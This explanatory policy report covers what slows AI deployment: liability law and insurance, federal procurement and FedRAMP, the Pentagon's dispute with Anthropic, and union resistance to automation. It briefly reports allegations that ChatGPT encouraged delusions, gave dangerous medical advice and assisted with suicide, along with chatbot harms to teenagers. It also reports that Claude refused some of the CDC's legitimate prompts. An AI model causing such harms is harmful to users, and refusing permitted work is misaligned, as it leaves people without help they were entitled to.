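Some insurers sell cover for AI risks rather than excluding them. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when a system performs worse than expected. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell to 85 percent from the 95 percent the insurer had measured, but not if the chatbot kept making mistakes at its usual rate. Doctronic has said that it holds malpractice insurance for its prescribing software, which is meant to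 act without a doctor.

An insurer that assesses an AI system before covering it does some of a regulator's work. The AMA wants laws that would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, according to Bettelheim. Such a law would make coverage a condition of sale, so if insurers declined to cover a type of system, it would be illegal to sell even though no legislator had decided to ban it.

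### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took care, and remains responsible for updates under its control. Free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.

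The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Software may therefore cost its maker more even if it is no more dangerous than before. If victims won twice as often, the expected loss in the earlier example would rise from 50 cents to $1. That service would still launch, but one closer to breaking even might not.

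Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Moffatt could not have used it against Air Canada, because he lost only money. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on national laws, which differ.

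### American states sue OpenAI

US states have begun suing AI companies under consumer protection law instead of waiting for new AI statutes. Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court counted a million users as a million violations, the maximum would be $10 billion, about forty times the Tesla verdict. Less than six weeks after suing OpenAI, the same attorney general asked the appeals court to overturn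 that verdict, so his office seems to support strict liability for some products but not others.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe even though they encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to how OpenAI collected children's data. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

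Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that all eight suits rest on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. A deception claim mainly concerns what the company told the public, so OpenAI could answer part of it by promising less, without changing ChatGPT. Florida's claims of negligence and strict liability, like those in private injury suits, put more pressure on OpenAI to change the design. So does the product liability argument that Kahana would apply to Nippon Life's case against OpenAI.

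### Doctors ask for protection

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief on liability for clinical AI, which it announced in *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*. The brief sets out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. It also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such clauses can leave a hospital paying for a developer's mistake.

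In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible if they required a doctor to use a product that then caused harm.

The AMA's case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when they are required to use an AI system and cannot check its output. For example, the system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results without the doctor being able to see that any were missing. The case is weaker when a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake. Human sign-off protects patients only if the person signing has a reason to check, and a broad shield would remove one of those reasons. The AMA also wants to reserve the status of practitioner for humans. Doctors can reasonably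 ask for authority over AI or for protection from its mistakes, but it is hard to justify giving them both in full.

The Cicero Institute's model bill would instead limit the developer's exposure by capping damages. Either measure might speed adoption by making one party more willing to go ahead. Neither reduces the harm, and the faster rollout comes at the expense of any victim who can't recover the full loss from someone else.

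### Evidence that lawsuits slow deployment

The American Medical Association told the White House that concerns about liability "create hesitation around adoption", while arguing for limits on physicians' liability. Yet an AMA survey found that 66 percent of physicians used AI in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Physicians Practice (2026). Liability experts in the same article worry that practices are adopting tools faster than they understand the contracts. Uncertain liability has therefore not stopped AI from entering medicine, but the survey counts paperwork as well as diagnosis, so doctors may be avoiding only the riskiest uses.

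Liability can even push doctors towards AI. Courts judge a doctor against the standard of care, or what a reasonable practitioner would do. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that this standard may come to include using AI. A radiologist who missed a tumour might then have to explain why she hadn't used software that would have found it.

There is better evidence that lawsuits make companies redesign their products. Families sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, over suicides and self-harm among teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law. That November the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed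 to the lawsuits alone. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise reports that some chatbot companies have changed their practices ahead of possible investigations, and in both accounts the companies kept operating.

Outright cancellations are harder to find, partly because companies rarely announce that their lawyers stopped a product. Cruise's robotaxis are a poor example because California had suspended the company's permits before General Motors gave up on them. Big developers can also survive large judgments. Tesla's 2025 revenue was about $95 billion, so the $243 million judgment was roughly one day's sales. A start-up facing the same judgment would probably close, which suggests that liability affects who deploys AI more than whether anyone does.

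Liability contributed to the collapse of small-aircraft manufacturing in America, an industry without such resources. Manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over planes that were sometimes decades old, though recession and a glut of used planes also contributed. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 but said it would return if the law changed. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production two years later.

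This history supports the view that clear liability speeds adoption, although the 1994 law also reduced liability. Rules that clearly put every loss on the developer would help insurers set prices but might still make some services unprofitable. Current evidence suggests that liability has mostly changed how companies design AI and whom they let use it. Insurance exclusions could make liability a stronger barrier, particularly for small firms.

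### When the supervisor takes the blame

A company can reduce its liability for an AI system without making the system safer, by making a person answerable for its failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the occupants. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking away from the road, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly, which was to watch a machine that rarely needed her to intervene.

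Medicine has a similar dispute. The Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidelines in 2024 that placed most responsibility on the physician who uses AI. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that the emphasis surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. The Tesla jury divided the blame in roughly this way, assigning most of it to the driver but still making the manufacturer pay.

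How liability is divided between the developer and the supervising doctor matters because bearing the risk costs money. In the example with one award per 100,000 cases, a doctor who took on all the liability would need at least $5 per signature to break even. If doctors underestimate the risk and sign for $3, the developer makes $1 a case, but it would lose $1 a case if it paid for its own mistakes.

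## Government purchasing rules and security authorization

A private company that accepts the liability risk can subscribe to an AI service as soon as its managers agree. A US government office needs money that Congress has appropriated, a contract that follows the purchasing rules, evidence that the service is secure enough for the office's data, and an official who will accept the remaining risk. It also can't agree to many vendors' standard terms, because they include indemnification clauses and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to promise open-ended payments.

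### From contract to first use

Anthropic's Claude is a useful example of this process because the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the approvals Claude received.

An agency first needs a *contract vehicle*, a standing agreement that lets it place orders without running a full competition each time. One is the Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk describes as a long-term, government-wide contract with pre-approved vendors. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule. A month earlier, Anthropic had won a separate two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

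The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011, reviews the security of cloud services so that agencies can share one assessment instead of each doing its own. On the traditional route, an outside assessor tests the service against 156 security controls at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, depending on how much harm a breach would do. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

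Even after FedRAMP approves a service, an agency official must grant an authorization to operate before that agency can use it. Under a 2022 law, the agency must presume that the FedRAMP assessment is adequate unless it can show a need for more. It must still check its own setup, such as who can log in and which records the AI can read. On its *Buy SI* page, GSA advises agencies to reuse other agencies' authorizations and to consult the five senior officials responsible for IT, AI, data, security and privacy. No good government-wide figure exists for how long agency authorization takes.

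The Defense Department also sorts cloud services by *impact level*. Level 2 covers public information, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Claude received FedRAMP High and Level 4 and 5 authorizations in June 2025. Anthropic also needed a facility clearance for classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months.

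Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, before its FedRAMP approval. The Defense Department later got its specialised version of Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. An AI developer can apparently reach officials sooner by putting its model inside a product that already has the necessary approvals.

M-25-21, one of two memoranda on AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use it. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before relying on such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. These requirements apply to software that decides disability claims, but most don't apply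 to a chatbot that summarises public reports. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directs agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and bars vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, so the Defense Department sets most of the rules for its own most sensitive uses.

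### How FedRAMP got faster

In spring 2025 FedRAMP launched 20x, an authorization route that replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence and doesn't require an agency sponsor. On the older route, a company without a federal customer had to persuade an agency to sponsor a product that the agency couldn't yet use.

Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that a FedRAMP authorization now takes about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year in 2024. FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and cleared its backlog. GovWhitePapers puts the 2024 total at 49 and reports that FedRAMP lost 50 staff and had its $22 million budget cut during the speed-up.

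Most of that increase came from faster reviews of applications on the older route. By September the new route had produced only 12 pilot authorizations, all at the Low level.

The five-week figure also leaves out much of a company's effort. In June 2025 FedRAMP (2025) counted 30 days or less "from submission to authorization", which excludes the time the company spent building its controls and preparing its evidence. If preparation takes nine months, cutting the review from twelve months to five weeks reduces the total from 21 months to about 10. The total time is roughly halved, although the review alone became about ten times faster.

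FedTech (2026) reports that FedRAMP is prioritizing AI services on 20x, its faster authorization route. However, the plan left High authorizations, which cover the most sensitive unclassified data, until the final phase, due to start in autumn 2026.

### Which delays catch real faults

The rise in output suggests that much of the old delay was time spent waiting for review. A year's wait did nothing to test a product's security, and FedRAMP removed most of that wait with fewer staff. It is harder to tell whether the faster reviews miss more faults, because there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of security incidents at services approved before and after the change.

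Some applications needed close examination. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes the pilot submissions as ranging from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP approved 12 of the 26 submissions and expected to approve some of the other 14 later.

Long reviews can also miss serious problems. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the expertise to check their work. Microsoft had passed the government's security reviews. It stopped the practice for Defense Department systems within days of the report.

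The case for cutting repeated checks is strongest when a second agency re-examines the same data centre for the same kind of data, which is the situation the 2022 presumption targets. Commercial audits may be harder to reuse. No company in the 20x pilot was interested in actively reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2, a security audit that many business customers request. The companies may have found these assessments a poor match for federal requirements, or preferred the new automated method.

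Repeated tests of an AI model are easier to justify, because each new version can behave differently. According to the district court, cloud providers and the Defense Department test every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. General approval also doesn't establish that a model suits a particular agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, but a short trial with the agency's own questions would probably have revealed the problem beforehand.

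### AI for a dollar, and then for half price

In August 2025 GSA began making government-wide deals with AI companies under its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, according to Government Executive (2025). Anthropic then offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google priced Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

| Product | First OneGov price | Price listed in November 2026 |
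|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 percent off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40 percent off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

An order under these deals cost $1, so it needed almost no budget and fell far below the $10,000 limit under which federal offices could then buy without seeking competing quotes. Agencies still needed the security approvals.

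Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, so the budget matters again. If an agency's 10,000 employees each use $20 of tokens a month at list price, the agency would pay $1.2 million a year at a 50% discount. An agency whose staff came to rely on the $1 version has to find that money or take the tool away. M-25-22 was meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

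### Whether officials use what they can get

FedScoop reported in August 2026 that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under the OneGov deals. The figure counts users and doesn't show how often they used the tools or for what.

The GAO's audit found that the number of generative AI uses, not users, at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. This growth came before the $1 deals and the faster FedRAMP reviews, so the old rules slowed adoption but didn't stop it. Because the audit's figures predate the $1 deals, they can't be used to measure how much cheaper access added.

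The military's experience suggests that access to AI alone is not enough. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot site for a workforce of about three million, and more than a million people had used it by February. The site started with Gemini and later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said in September 2026 that it was possible to get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox.

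The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate. Access also varied, and a Pentagon team had been teaching sailors to build AI agents in July. For this official, though, the main barrier was now getting permission to connect the chatbot to the systems where the work happens, rather than buying it or getting it approved. Other officials get around such limits by using unapproved tools.

### Britain's lighter approvals

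Britain has no direct equivalent of FedRAMP. Suppliers list their services in a government catalogue called G-Cloud and describe their own security against 14 published principles. Each department then decides whether the security is good enough.

This lighter system didn't lead to rapid adoption of AI. In a 2023 survey of 87 government bodies by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later pointed to ageing technology, which made up an estimated 28 percent of central government's systems. This rough comparison suggests that an agency with a fast security review could still struggle to use AI if its records are in old databases.

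Britain has better evidence than the United States on what happens after government staff get access to AI tools. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences and found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. Self-reported time savings are therefore weak evidence that purchasing reform improves public services.

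### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

A government can also use its buying power to remove a developer's own restrictions. In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both relied on the contract alone, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

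In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a *supply chain risk* under two laws, meaning a supplier whose product could endanger national security systems.

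The department's argument is partly about democratic control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, says a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). The department also argued that there was a practical risk, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could change how it behaves. One of Anthropic's executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and the department said this made it doubt whether the software would keep working.

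Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. It said its executive's question had been misunderstood. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company didn't object to the operation. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Both sides accept that the department may choose a different AI company, but they disagree over whether it may also label a supplier a security threat for insisting on openly stated restrictions.

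### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The 2010 law at issue defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Her most persuasive evidence is how the department behaved at the time. The day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government also kept discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. No one disputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

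On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. The 2018 law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. It answered the point about deployed models by noting that the department will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training.

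The rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk, because the two laws define it in different words. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Judge Lin, in California, saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw a refusal to accept an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her objection is serious because almost every AI developer retrains its models and most have terms of use. The majority's argument is stronger where the military depends on a single model and can't replace it quickly.

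### Where the dispute stands

Vincent reports that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude by 10 September. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report, said in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. That was about a month after the department's own 180-day deadline. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said users had liked the replacements from OpenAI and xAI, and that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

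On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

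The Pentagon currently excludes Claude and bars its contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while GSA offers it to every federal agency at a 40 percent discount. Claude had passed the same security reviews in both cases. The ban has limited sales of Claude far more than the military's use of AI, because competitors were willing to supply their models on the Pentagon's terms.

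## Unions and organised workers

A union can shut out every AI supplier at once, because it objects to the automation itself. In contrast, when the Pentagon excluded Claude, other AI developers took over the work. Unions win contract clauses that limit automation and back them with the threat of a strike, persuade governments to require a person on the job, or lobby against the permit a company needs before it can start.

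### The dockworkers' agreement

The International Longshoremen's Association represents about 45,000 dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas. In June 2024 it broke off contract talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union labour. Its members went on strike on 1 October. Analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated the cost to the economy at around $4 billion a day. After three days the employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and the dockworkers went back to work, although the two sides had not yet agreed on automation.

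The two sides agreed in January 2025 on a contract that runs until September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may still install semi-automated cranes, which stack containers by themselves but leave delicate steps, such as setting a container on a truck, to a remote operator. In return, employers must add workers, reportedly at least one for each new crane. A port can therefore use the cranes to fit more containers into its yard, but it will struggle to use them to cut its workforce.

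Dockworkers have unusual leverage because a small number of them control a bottleneck. One union covers the whole East Coast and the Gulf, so a shipping line can avoid a strike only by sending cargo through the Pacific ports, Canada or Mexico. Donald Trump also endorsed the union's position on automation a month before the settlement. But a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety, and the union has to win the clause again in 2030.

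The US West Coast dockworkers' union accepted mechanisation in 1960 in exchange for guaranteed pay and money for early retirement, and its 2008 contract explicitly let employers automate terminals. Los Angeles and Long Beach now have several automated terminals.

The East Coast ban probably costs shippers less than one might expect. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered productivity by 7 to 15 percent. If these results are typical, the dispute is mostly over who gets the savings on labour, and automation would do little to speed up service for customers.

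### What writers and actors won

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. The contract that followed restricts AI in film and television without banning it. Under its terms, AI is not a writer, so a studio can't use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. It can't require writers to use AI, but they may do so if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

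The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, and its main gains on AI were rules on consent and pay. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica and must give the actor a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the actor took part in making the replica, the studio generally pays for the days the actor would have worked to film the scene in person. To use a wholly synthetic performer, the studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Video game performers struck for almost 11 months in 2024 and 2025 and won similar rules, including the right to suspend consent to the use of their replicas in new work during a strike.

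Suspending consent during a strike matters because an employer who already has a replica of a worker's voice, and permission to use it, could otherwise undermine the strike by continuing production. Dockworkers don't yet face this problem to the same degree.

The Hollywood writers' contract came up for renewal on 1 May 2026 and the actors' contract on 30 June. Months earlier, a company had introduced Tilly Norwood, a synthetic "actress", and SAG-AFTRA had suggested a fee that studios would pay the union whenever they used such a performer. The fee would make synthetic performers more expensive without banning them. If the fee were high enough, studios would still hire people, but the union would have to keep raising the fee if the cost of synthetic performers kept falling.

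These clauses bind only the companies that sign them. A start-up that makes films entirely with AI and employs no guild members can ignore them. The guilds' leverage depends on studios still needing human stars and writers, so it would weaken if audiences came to accept films without them.

### Train crews in America and Europe

Rail workers have less freedom to strike because Congress can impose a contract on them, as it did in December 2022 to prevent a national stoppage. This makes rules on crew size especially valuable to them.

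American railways show that a staffing requirement can long outlast its original purpose. Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives, and a 1937 agreement kept them aboard many diesels, which have no fire. The railways won the right to phase out about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service only in 1963, after Congress ordered arbitration. Some state laws on minimum crew sizes lasted longer, and the Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's in 1968.

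The current dispute is about the conductor, who is usually the second person on a freight train. Conductors help watch signals, but a safety system called positive train control can now stop a train before it runs a red signal. The system covers most main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous cargo. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, while conceding that it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person trains were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a two-person rule, with some exceptions, in 2024. These reversals followed changes of administration more closely than any new evidence.

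Accidents also leave it unclear whether larger crews make trains safer. In 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, after its only crew member had parked it for the night. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster. The train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people aboard.

In much of Europe, a single driver runs a freight train. Railways cite this as evidence that American crews are too large, but the comparison is imperfect because European freight trains are rarely longer than about 750 metres, while some American ones exceed three kilometres. If a coupling breaks at the far end, a lone driver has to walk there. At five kilometres an hour, that takes 9 minutes on the European train and 36 on the American one, during which the train may be blocking a road crossing. The conductor therefore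 still has practical work to do, unlike the fireman on a diesel, although a railway could instead send staff by truck.

Some European metros also keep staff on trains that can drive themselves. London's Victoria line has run automatically since it opened in 1968, with an operator in every cab. Paris Métro line 1 had removed its drivers by 2012, after an agreement with unions to move them to other jobs. This suggests that guaranteeing jobs for existing workers can end a staffing rule when better technology alone would not.

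### Nurses and AI providers

Nurses are campaigning against the Cicero Institute's model bill for licensing AI companies as healthcare providers. The AFT, a union of teachers and health workers, sets out its nurses' and doctors' objections in *Healthcare workers warn*. They say it is unclear who would be accountable for an AI provider's mistakes, and that rural hospitals would use software as an excuse not to hire. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, argues that AI would worsen the shortage of doctors by discouraging students from entering primary care. That might happen, but it would take years, and patients who can't find a doctor need care now.

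The nurses object most specifically to a clause that would outlaw rules protecting a profession's market share or economic interests. They fear that hospitals would use it to challenge minimum staffing levels. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. While that law stands, a hospital can give its nurses AI tools but can't then assign each of them ten patients.

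Some evidence suggests that such ratios protect patients. Linda Aiken and colleagues estimated in 2010 that with California's staffing levels, surgical deaths would have been about 14 percent lower in New Jersey and 11 percent lower in Pennsylvania. The study was observational, and because it predates modern AI, it can't show how many nurses a ward with good monitoring software would need.

Oregon has passed a milder law that bars companies from calling their software a nurse but doesn't stop the software from doing much of a nurse's work. Nurses can also strike, and those who walked out of several large New York City hospitals in early 2026 included AI safeguards among their demands. However, US health workers' unions must give ten days' notice of a strike, which gives hospitals time to bring in temporary staff.

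### New York's governor withdraws her proposal

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers can't bargain with Waymo because it doesn't employ them, so they have had to lobby the officials who decide whether robotaxis may operate.

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting cities outside New York City opt into driverless taxi pilot programmes, for which each company would pay a $1 million fee. She withdrew the plan on 19 February. After talking to stakeholders and legislators, her office said "the support was not there", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026).

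Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributes the reversal to pushback from labour and lawmakers. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, also opposed the plan, and street-safety groups were sceptical. Neither house of the legislature had yet published its response to the budget, so the unions did not have to win a vote.

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) puts much of the blame on the taxi lobby. That explains the outcome in New York City better than the outcome of Hochul's plan, which excluded the city. Uber's part is also easy to overstate. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) shows that Uber reported $10.3 million in state lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Waymo $1.1 million, but most of Uber's money went to a campaign on car insurance.

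In New York City, Waymo had been testing eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a specialist behind the wheel. Its state and city permits both expired on 31 March. The Transport Workers Union, which had called for an end to the tests, says the city declined to renew its permit. But the city also requires companies to have a state permit, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, so it probably couldn't have kept the tests going by itself. Waymo hoped the legislature would renew the state permit in the budget.

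Safety doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor in the end of Waymo's testing in New York City. Waymo reported no collisions during the tests, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026), though tests of eight supervised cars are weak evidence about the safety of a driverless service. The city said safety was its top priority in testing and workers would be central to any policy on autonomous vehicles. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had joined taxi drivers in a 2021 hunger strike over their debts.

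New York's drivers are also better organised than most. An essay in Vital City, a journal of urban policy, cites a 2024 survey in which 81 percent of the city's for-hire drivers worked at least 32 hours a week and 80 percent had no other income. It adds that in late 2025 Waymo offered the governor a $20 million fund for displaced workers, which would have been about $111 for each of the 180,000 drivers the city licenses.

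The dispute continues. Two legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis, and in September a Waymo-funded group began campaigning to allow them, as Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. The group's board includes a former head of the state's motor vehicle department, who says he knows how to talk to unions because all 3,000 of his employees were union members.

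### Massachusetts drops a permit clause

Eric Paley, the Massachusetts economic development secretary, called driverless cars a "moral imperative" early in 2026 because of Waymo's safety record. He asked whether anyone would protect emergency room workers by withholding a vaccine that kept 80 percent of people out of the emergency room, according to Agency Checklists (2026), an insurance news site.

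That spring his office considered adding a clause to an economic development bill that would have let companies like Waymo operate. Union leaders rejected the idea in meetings with Paley in April and May. *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the leaders feared driverless vehicles would spread to trucking and public transport. Governor Maura Healey filed the bill without the clause, and neither chamber added it.

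The Boston Globe revealed this only on 30 November. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the App Drivers Union, which represents about 70,000 drivers. Drivers voted to form that union only in May, according to *‘This affects our income’* (Adame, 2026), so it can't deserve all the credit for talks that began in April. Older unions, including the Teamsters, had rallied against driverless cars a year earlier. MASSterList, a political newsletter, noted that Healey was up for re-election in 2026, and her relations with unions were already strained.

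Labour's role is clearest in Massachusetts, where the administration had publicly argued that driverless cars were safer but gave way after meeting the unions. These accounts don't mention taxi owners. Voters' concerns about safety may also have influenced the decision. A union-funded poll found that three quarters of the state's voters opposed driverless vehicles, with safety a top concern. The poll's funding is a reason for caution, but a national Pew poll in February found that 71 percent of Americans would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a driverless vehicle.

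### Minneapolis votes for a human monitor

On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted to require a licensed driver in every robotaxi as a monitor. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that these drivers would have had immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. They would have earned at least the minimum wage, and the rule would have taken effect in October 2027. Boston councillors had proposed a similar requirement a year earlier, along with a study of the effect on drivers' jobs.

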